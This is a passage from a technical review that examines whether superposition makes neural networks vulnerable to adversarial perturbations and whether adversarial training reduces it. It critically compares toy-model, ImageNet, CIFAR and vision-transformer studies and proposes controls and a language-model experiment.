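Let w_s and w_t be the rows of W_d that read out the true class s and the attacker's target t. An attack δ changes the gap between their scores, z_t − z_s, by (w_t − w_s)ᵀWₑδ. For an attack of fixed length, this is largest when

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

So the best attack changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_t − w_s. If all the class directions are perpendicular, only the numbers for s and t change, but if the directions overlap, the attacker can also use the numbers for classes unrelated to the decision.

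The pentagon shows how much this helps. Suppose that five classes have one input number each, and that the network both writes and reads them along the five pentagon directions. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the inputs for classes 3 and 5 by more (1.12 in relative terms) than those for classes 1 and 2 (0.69). If inputs can't fall below zero, an attack on an input containing only class 1 might look like this:

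| Class | Original input | Altered input | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.81 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.22 |

Class 1 still has more than twice as much evidence as any other class, but the network now chooses class 2. If the directions were perpendicular, the scores would equal the inputs and the network would still correctly choose class 1.

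Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by a standard multi-step search. The cosine between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. This agreement shows what the attacks look like but not why they succeed, because the search should end up close to the formula whether or not the directions overlap. In a linear network, the gap between two scores has the same slope everywhere, and the search follows the slope of the loss. An independent replication in 2026 found cosines of 1.00. Its targeted attacks matched the formula even in networks with a dimension for every class, where they failed to change the answer.

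Removing the superposition gives better evidence. When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 tries at any attack size they tested. They also kept the number of dimensions at two and added classes. For uncorrelated inputs and an attack size of 0.1, accuracy under attack was 100 per cent with two classes, 88 with four, 75 with six and 56 with eight. In a third experiment, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

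The replication found the same decline, though its exact figures differ, partly because it trained the networks for longer and searched harder for attacks. Accuracy under attack fell from 100 to 19 per cent in two dimensions as the number of classes rose from two to eight, and from 97 to 30 per cent in five dimensions as the number rose from five to twenty. The network with 97 per cent accuracy had a dimension for every class, so some errors under attack remained even when there was no need for superposition.

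The geometry also helps to explain why an attack made for one network often fools another. The best attack depends only on dot products between directions, so rotating all of a network's directions together leaves it unchanged. Two networks with the same arrangement therefore share the same best attacks, even if their coordinates differ. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement by changing which inputs occurred together:

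- With independent inputs, networks trained from different seeds arranged the classes differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred.
- With inputs correlated in pairs, 33 per cent transferred.
- With inputs correlated in a ring, so that each class tended to occur with its neighbours, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98 per cent transferred.

The replication showed the same trend with different magnitudes. Stevinson and colleagues describe paired features as becoming perpendicular, but in the replication this happened only when there was enough room. Otherwise, the paired features collapsed onto a shared direction, much like the merging features in the original toy model.

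These experiments make a good case that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability in small networks. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary, and one of their networks is a counterexample. This network has about 155,000 parameters and adds two whole numbers, then gives the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. It represents the numbers by sines and cosines in perpendicular directions, so these features are not in superposition. An attack of length 0.17 still made it get 0 + 0 wrong, whereas noise had to reach a length of 2.04 to have the same effect. The attack worked by corrupting the sines and cosines that the calculation depends on. Pruning features to reduce overlap would not obviously protect a network like this one.

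### What adversarial training changes

If superposition makes toy models vulnerable, training them to resist attacks might reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues tried this briefly in 2022, using their calculated attack against a randomly chosen feature. Superposition fell, but they had to increase the size of the attacks to 80 per cent of the input length to eliminate it. They found this unsatisfying and thought stronger kinds of attack might work better, but did not pursue the idea.

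Gorton and Lewis describe their experiment as the first they know of to show that robustness affects superposition. That claim is a little too strong given the earlier attempt, but their experiment is much more thorough. They trained new models across the same range of densities for 150,000 steps, weighting the losses on clean and altered inputs equally. They made the altered inputs with the noise-and-gradient attack, at 10 per cent of each input's length.

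At a given density, the robust models were less vulnerable than the standard ones and had fewer features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis graph this drop but don't state its size. In one pair of models, they measured interference as the average overlap between different features, which was about twice as large in the standard model as in the robust one. An attack on the standard model activated many overlapping features at once, while altered inputs to the robust model activated about as few features as clean ones.

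The hypothesis predicts this result, but it doesn't establish pruning, because features per dimension also falls when columns get shorter, even if none disappears. Shortening every column by 29 per cent would halve both this measure and every overlap, while leaving all the angles unchanged. Gorton and Lewis also report that robust and standard models trained at the same density had strikingly similar geometries, which fits shortening at least as well as it fits pruning.

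A network could also defend itself without changing W at all. In the earlier example, an attack of length 0.15 raised the target's readout by 0.45, and the bias absorbed only 0.3 of it. Any of these changes would be just enough to block the attack:

| Change | Features per dimension | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop 500 of the 900 other features | Falls from 9 to 4 | The network no longer represents those features |
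| Shorten every direction from 1 to 0.82 | Falls from 9 to 6 | Every signal reads a third lower |
| Lower the bias from −0.3 to −0.45 | Stays at 9 | The network misses more faint signals |

A fourth option, spreading the directions further apart, isn't realistic here because the typical overlap among 901 directions in 100 dimensions can't fall much below 0.09. To get smaller overlaps between directions of length 1, a network has to drop some features.

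Surprisingly, Gorton and Lewis's robust models were often harder to attack than standard models with the same number of features per dimension, which suggests that something besides the feature count changed. The two researchers conjecture that some patterns of overlap are safer than others. A lower bias b would have the same effect, because the measure of features per dimension ignores it. Part of the extra resistance may also be specific to the attack, since the main test used the same one-step method as the training. A multi-step attack on the same models would show whether the advantage is real.

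Gorton and Lewis explain the 150,000 training steps by citing the common practice of training robust networks for longer than standard ones. If they trained their standard models for fewer steps, that could account for some of the difference, because Bal found that toy models can show superposition early in training that later disappears. His clearest cases were on sparser data than theirs, so training length probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but training both kinds of model for the same number of steps would rule it out.

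In a toy model, it is easy to check whether adversarial training prunes features, shortens them, or changes the bias. Pruning would leave some columns of W near length zero and the rest about as long as before, shortening would affect every column, and a change in bias would appear in b. The total that Gorton and Lewis report can't distinguish pruning from shortening and doesn't include changes in b. In trained networks, even the direction of the change is uncertain, since Bereska and colleagues find that adversarial training can raise the number of effective features while making a network more robust.

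## Adversarial training in image and language networks

Two studies from 2025 used SAEs to test whether adversarial training also reduces superposition in trained networks. Gorton and Lewis concluded that it does in image classifiers, while Bereska and colleagues concluded that it can reduce or increase superposition, depending on the task and the size of the network.

### Lower SAE error in robust ImageNet networks

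Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet and released in 2020. One had standard training, and the others were trained on attacks with a maximum length of 1, 3 or 5. Even an attack of length 5, if spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in a photograph, changes each value by only about 1.3 per cent of its range.

Gorton and Lewis fitted TopK SAEs with 8, 16 and 32 active latents to the outputs of the networks' four residual stages. At each sparsity level, the more robust a network was, the lower its reconstruction error. Smaller activations in the robust networks can't explain this, because they standardised each network's activations separately. The trend also holds across several levels of robustness, which is better evidence than a difference between two networks.

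However, they seem to have had only one network at each level. If the errors differed only by chance, four networks would still fall in the predicted order one time in 24. Testing three values of k doesn't help much with this, because all three tests use the same four networks.

The values of k may also be too low. Gorton and Lewis report an L0 of 126 for the last stage on ordinary images, presumably from the L1 SAEs they also trained, since L0 can't vary in a TopK SAE. If a typical input has about 126 active features, an SAE with 32 active latents must omit most of them. The SAE's error would then be lower for a robust network if each photograph activated fewer of the network's features, even if the total number of features were the same. Reporting the L1 SAEs' L0 for each level of robustness would show whether this happened.

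The L0 of 126 comes from the second experiment, which compared ordinary and attacked images. The table shows the average number of active latents over 100,000 images of each kind.

| Site | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

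The large rise in L0 occurs only in the last stage and only under the multi-step attack. Gorton and Lewis suggest that multi-step attacks better exploit interference that builds up from layer to layer. But a stronger attack should change the final activations more under almost any explanation, and unfamiliar activations can also raise L0.

This experiment provides little evidence about pruning because Gorton and Lewis don't state whether the attacked network was standard or robust. Running it on both kinds of network would be more informative. If adversarial training reduces interference, an equally large attack should raise L0 less in the robust network, as it did in their toy models.

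It is also unclear which networks Stevinson and colleagues studied. They give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which match ResNet-50, a classifier with about 26 million parameters. But they give the width of the final representation as 512, which matches ResNet-18, whose stages have widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512. So either the stage widths are a mistake or the networks were ResNet-50s. The trend would hold in both cases, as long as all four networks had the same architecture. But the dictionaries were eight times the layer's width, so the last stage's SAE could have had either 4,096 or 16,384 latents.

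### Effective features can rise or fall

Bereska and colleagues trained many more networks, on much simpler images. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They trained fully connected networks (MLPs), convolutional networks (CNNs) and ResNet-18s to sort the images into 2 to 10 classes. The single-layer MLPs had 8 to 512 hidden units, the single-layer CNNs had 8 to 64 filters, and the ResNet-18s ranged from a quarter to twice the normal width.

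The strength of the attacks used in training, ε, was 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Bereska and colleagues fitted L1 SAEs to each network, with λ = 0.1 and dictionaries four times the layer's width, and calculated the effective number of features, F. They tested three hypotheses:

1. Adversarial training reduces superposition under all conditions.
2. Harder tasks shift its effect towards fewer effective features.
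3. Larger networks shift its effect towards more effective features.

The results contradicted the first hypothesis and supported the other two. On two-class tasks, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its value in the standard network. On ten-class tasks, it lowered F by up to 60 per cent, particularly in early layers. On three-class tasks, F often rose under weak adversarial training and fell below its starting value under strong training.

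Bereska and colleagues combined these results by fitting a straight line to F against ε and dividing its slope by the standard network's F. A normalised slope of −2 means that F is 60 per cent lower than in the standard network at ε = 0.3. The normalised slope fell by 0.745 with each increase in the number of classes, from two to three, then five, then ten. Going from two classes to ten therefore lowers the predicted F at ε = 0.3 by about two thirds of the standard network's value.

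Network size had the opposite effect. Single-layer networks with only 8 units or filters lost effective features regardless of the number of classes, while the largest, with 512 units or 64 filters, gained them even with ten classes.

In the ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, the effect depended on depth. Early layers lost up to 50 per cent of their effective features, middle layers changed little, and the number of effective features in the last two stages grew up to fourfold. At a quarter of the normal width, the growth in the late layers disappeared and the losses in the early layers shrank. Bereska and colleagues suggest that an attacker can easily exploit the simple properties that early layers represent by making tiny changes to an image. Later layers represent more abstract properties, so they may be able to add features safely.

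They explain the overall pattern with two regimes. In the abundance regime, the network has more capacity than the task needs, so it can add features that help it resist attacks. For example, a wide network that only has to distinguish a 3 from an 8 could learn several independent cues, and an attacker would have to change most of them. In the scarcity regime, the task already takes up the network's capacity, so the network keeps fewer features, as the toy models predict.

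These networks may have become more robust without gaining interference, even though F grew. F can't exceed the number of latents, which is four times the layer's width, so a layer whose F grew fourfold must have started with no more effective features than dimensions. By Bereska and colleagues' measure, this layer had no superposition before adversarial training, so it had room for some new features without overlap. Even if the layer had superposition afterward, F doesn't measure how strongly the directions overlap. The growth is strong evidence against the claim that robust networks always have fewer effective features, but much weaker evidence against the claim that interference makes networks vulnerable.

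### How reliable the two regimes are

Bereska and colleagues list several patterns that they can't explain, including that F rose and then fell in three-class tasks. MLPs trained on two classes sometimes had fewer effective features than MLPs trained on three, which contradicts the second hypothesis. The largest losses were in the first layer of MLPs but the second layer of CNNs. The difference in F between ordinary and attacked images was sometimes negligible and sometimes large. The CNN results were statistically stronger (p below 0.02) than the equivalent MLP results (p around 0.09), so the evidence from MLPs alone is weak.

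Some of these irregularities may come from how they measured F. They evaluated each network on ordinary images and on images attacked at the strength used in its training. Their graphs show the two kinds of image separately, but their statistical tests pool them. Suppose F is 100 on ordinary images in both the standard and the robust network, but 130 on attacked images in the robust one. The standard network has ε = 0, so its "attacked" images are unaltered and F is 100 on them too. The pooled average is then 100 for the standard network and 115 for the robust one, even though F is the same in both on ordinary images. Pooling also counts each network twice, which makes the results look more certain than they are unless the test corrects for it.

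The fixed L1 penalty is a more serious problem because its effect depends on the scale of the activations. The paper's main text doesn't mention rescaling them. If adversarial training made activations smaller in early layers and larger in late ones, F could fall in early layers and rise in late ones without any change in the features. A slightly weaker effective penalty might also allow feature splitting, since 0.1 was the lowest penalty at which F levelled off in the paper's parity test.

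The ResNet-18 result comes from only four widths: a quarter, a half, one and two times the normal width. The slope increased by 31 for each unit of the natural logarithm of width, or by about 65 over the whole range, and approached 80 in the widest network. At ε = 0.3, a slope of 80 would mean 25 times as many effective features, but the largest reported growth is fourfold. The CIFAR-10 attacks presumably used a much smaller ε. At ε = 0.03, a common limit for that dataset, the same slope would mean about 3.4 times as many. The ResNet-18 slopes are therefore not comparable with the MNIST ones.

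These slopes also depend mostly on the late layers, because Bereska and colleagues weight each layer by its number of parameters. About three quarters of a ResNet-18's parameters are in its last stage. If F quadrupled there and halved everywhere else, the weighted average would still be about three times its original value. Weighting the stages equally would give a much smaller increase, so reporting each layer separately is better.

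The difference between datasets is also less certain than its printed uncertainty suggests. Slopes were lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST by an average of 1.467, with a printed uncertainty of 0.156. But the reported t statistic of −2.405 implies a standard error of about 0.61, and the p value of 0.047 is only just below the usual threshold. The evidence that more classes shift the effect towards reduction is stronger than the evidence that harder images do.

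### Whether the two studies conflict

The table compares the two studies.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | ImageNet, with 1,000 classes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 2 to 10 classes |
| Attacks in training | Multi-pixel changes with a total length of up to 1, 3 or 5 | Multi-step attacks with ε of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, presumably weaker on CIFAR-10 |
| Images used for the main measure | Ordinary | Ordinary and attacked, pooled in the tests |
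| Normalisation | Each network's own mean and standard deviation | None mentioned in the main text |
| SAE | TopK with 8, 16 or 32 active latents; dictionary 8 times the width | L1 with λ = 0.1; dictionary 4 times the width |
| Measure | Reconstruction error | Effective features, F |
| Layers | Outputs of four residual stages | Separate layers, then an average weighted by parameters |
| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error | Higher or lower F |

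The closest comparison is between the ResNet-18s. Adversarial training lowered the SAE error on ImageNet and raised F in the late layers on CIFAR-10. Both findings could be true of the same network, although they seem to conflict.

Suppose a standard network has 100 equally strong, perpendicular features, with exactly 20 active on each input, and a robust network of the same width has 200 such features, with exactly 10 active on each input. An SAE that has found all these features but can activate only 8 latents per input leaves out 60 per cent of the variance in the standard network and 20 per cent in the robust one. If the features are equally common, F doubles from 100 to 200. Gorton and Lewis's measure would therefore indicate less superposition in the robust network and Bereska and colleagues' measure would indicate more, although neither network has any superposition because the features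 are perpendicular.

Calculating both measures on the same networks would be the quickest way to find out whether they disagree in practice. Gorton and Lewis's TopK SAEs would be suitable, since their results don't depend on the scale of the activations. If F also falls as the ImageNet networks become more robust, the difference between the studies probably comes from the networks or tasks. If F rises, the difference comes at least partly from the measures.

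The scarcity regime could reconcile the studies. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 has to distinguish 1,000 classes using a final representation with 512 dimensions. This is much more demanding than CIFAR-10 for the same architecture, so adversarial training should reduce the number of features. The lower SAE error fits this prediction if it indicates fewer features.

But Bereska and colleagues don't define the ratio of task demands to capacity precisely enough to calculate it for a new network. CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST, yet the late layers of ResNet-18 gained effective features on CIFAR-10, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to the network's large capacity. If the SAE error had risen on ImageNet, one could have attributed that to ample capacity too. The ImageNet result is therefore compatible with the scarcity regime, but the theory did not predict it.

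A better test would change only the number of classes and keep the images and the network the same. Researchers could train pairs of standard and robust ResNet-18s on 2, 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the same number of photographs and the same attacks each time. If the two-regime theory holds, adversarial training should raise F when there are few classes and lower it when there are many. Doubling the network's width should increase the number of classes at which F starts to fall instead of rise. If F changed in the same direction for every pair, the theory would be wrong for these networks.

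### Other explanations and how to test them

Shi and colleagues point out that untested confounds limit what the SAE error can show about feature counts and interference. They also say that interpreters of F must account for SAE failures before treating it as a network's allocation of capacity. The table lists the main alternative explanations for both studies' results, with a control for each.

| Explanation other than a change in the number of features | What it could produce | Control |
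|---|---|---|
| Activations vary in fewer directions | Lower SAE error | Gaussian data with each network's mean and covariance |
| Each photograph activates fewer features | Lower SAE error at fixed k | Error at several values of k, including values above 126 |
| Activations are less noisy | Lower SAE error | Larger dictionaries, which can recover missed features but not noise |
| Activations change in size | Higher or lower F | Rescaling by one constant per network, or TopK SAEs |
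| The sample includes attacked images | Higher or lower F | The same ordinary images for every network |
| Spare latents split features | Higher F | Several dictionary sizes |

Differences in accuracy need a separate control, because a reduction in the number of features could be real but unrelated to resisting attacks. Adversarially trained networks usually classify ordinary images less accurately than standard ones. A robust network may therefore have fewer features because it has learned less about the images, as a poorly trained standard network would.

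Researchers could test this by stopping the training of a standard network once its accuracy matches that of the robust one. If the two networks have the same SAE error and F, the lower accuracy is enough to explain the result. Stopping early is an imperfect control because features may also change as training continues, so a standard network trained to completion on fewer photographs would be a useful second control.

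Another useful control is a network trained on images with random noise. Like adversarial training, this could teach the network to ignore faint texture, but random noise doesn't target the overlaps between features. If noise of a suitable strength lowers the SAE error as much as adversarial training does but protects much less against attacks, the lower error is not specific to robustness.

MNIST may also allow a simple defence because most of its pixels are nearly black or white. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network can undo most of the attack by treating values below one half as black and values above it as white. The first layer then represents fewer shades of grey, so F may fall there even if the network has lost no property of the digit. Ordinary photographs contain many intermediate values, so this defence would destroy useful information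 in them.

None of these controls would show which features disappeared, because both studies report totals for a layer and neither tracks specific features from a standard network to a robust one.

### Attacks on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues avoided SAEs by studying the final layer of a classifier, where they could read each class's direction from the weights. They trained vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet. Each transformer had 12 layers of width 384 and roughly 21 million parameters. Before the final layer, they added a bottleneck whose number of dimensions ranged from a fifth of the number of classes to the full number.

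For each successful attack, they calculated how much the altered pixels should raise or lower the score of every class. They compared this with the overlap between each class's direction and w_t − w_s, the direction from the true class to the attacker's target. They left out the true class and the target because the attack has to change their scores. If attacks exploit interference, the scores of the remaining classes should change in proportion to their overlaps. In one example, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score.

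On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with ten dimensions, enough for every class to have its own. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100. The other two datasets showed the same trend. Attacks therefore affect unrelated classes more predictably when the classes have fewer dimensions to share.

Some of the correlation in two dimensions is unavoidable. If the class directions were evenly spaced around a circle and an attack moved the activations in a random direction that favoured the target over the true class, the average correlation would still be roughly 0.6. That makes 0.6 a better baseline than zero, and the measured 0.89 is clearly above it. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate on ordinary images than the ten-dimensional one, at 59 per cent compared with 89 per cent. Lower accuracy probably doesn't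 explain the trend in interference, because Stevinson and colleagues found the same trend in ResNet-50s whose accuracy depended less on the bottleneck.

An appendix experiment with similar transformers gives a better idea of how much this interference affects robustness. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.01, the network with ten dimensions kept 82 per cent of its normal accuracy and the network with two kept 62 per cent. At 0.05, they kept 11 and 5 per cent. The two-dimensional bottleneck made the network more vulnerable, but even the ten-dimensional network, which didn't need overlapping class directions, lost most of its accuracy under the stronger attack. Interference in earlier layers or something unrelated to superposition could explain the remaining vulnerability.

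Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers without a bottleneck and increased weight decay. From the lowest setting to the highest, the number of directions containing 95 per cent of the variance in the final representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlaps rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

This result suggests that SAE error may be a misleading measure of superposition. An SAE with 8 active latents could reproduce at least 95 per cent of the variance in those 6 directions if it had a latent for each positive and negative direction. Its low error would suggest little superposition, even though this is the network where attacks follow the overlaps between classes most closely. If adversarial training also concentrated activations in fewer directions, SAE error could fall while interference between class directions increased.

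The vision transformer experiments don't show whether adversarial training prunes features, because Stevinson and colleagues didn't adversarially train any of these transformers. They list the effect of this training on how features are arranged as a question for future work.

### The largest networks tested

None of these studies tests feature pruning in a production-scale network. The largest adversarially trained network is probably Bereska and colleagues' double-width ResNet-18. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so this network would have about 45 million if they started from the standard design. GPT-3 has almost 4,000 times as many. The largest adversarially trained networks for full-size photographs are Gorton and Lewis's classifiers, which have about 12 million parameters if they are ResNet-18s and 26 million if they are ResNet-50s.

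Small networks may be a poor guide to larger ones. Stevinson and colleagues note that larger networks have more room for features but also seem to represent more of them, so superposition may persist. A larger network could therefore be in either of the two regimes that Bereska and colleagues describe. They suggest that very large networks might escape capacity limits entirely, and propose testing language models with billions of parameters.

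One of Stevinson and colleagues' findings changed with a larger, pretrained network. Their small transformers arranged the ten CIFAR-10 classes similarly across seeds. When they instead started from a larger transformer trained on about 14 million images, the class directions were almost equally spaced and their order varied between seeds. They attribute this to the network's near-perfect accuracy, which left no consistent pattern of confusion between classes to shape the arrangement.

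They also ran a preliminary SAE experiment on the image encoder of a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions. The encoder has 12 layers and about 88 million parameters. The experiment tests whether SAEs can be used on attacked images in a network of this size. It can't show the effect of adversarial training, because the encoder had standard training. They used published SAEs with 49,152 latents and prepared 10,000 pairs of ordinary and attacked images. The encoder classified all the ordinary images correctly and all the attacked ones incorrectly.

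Replacing the last layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 100 to 86 per cent and raised it on attacked images from 0 to 11 per cent. Doing the same at the three earlier layers tested changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. The reconstructions therefore preserve most of what makes the attacks succeed, so SAEs can be used to study attacks on such an encoder, although the latents might split or merge its features. A comparison with an adversarially trained encoder is still missing, and it should use SAEs fitted to both encoders with the same settings.

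Language models raise a further difficulty because the toy-model argument relies on an attacker making tiny changes to many features at once. An attacker can do this to an image by altering every pixel slightly, but someone attacking a deployed language model usually has to choose whole tokens. Researchers can instead make small changes to the vectors that represent tokens, or to later activations, and train the model to resist them. This would test the toy-model prediction more closely than training on adversarial prompts.

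A language model can also become more robust by learning to recognise an attack and refuse to answer. It might then gain features for suspicious prompts while keeping all its old ones, so a higher feature count wouldn't show that interference had increased. Stevinson and colleagues cite Howe and colleagues (2025), who found that adversarial training protected models mainly against the type of attack used in training. This is another reason to measure interference directly, since a model could learn to resist one kind of prompt without changing how it stores most of its features.

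An open model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2 2B, would be a practical starting point. Researchers could train one copy on text with small adversarial changes to the token vectors and another on the same text without the changes, for the same number of steps. Comparing the two copies would separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of additional training. Their features would also be easier to match because the copies would roughly share coordinates. At 2 billion parameters, the model would be more than 40 times the size of the largest ResNet-18, though still much smaller than many deployed models.
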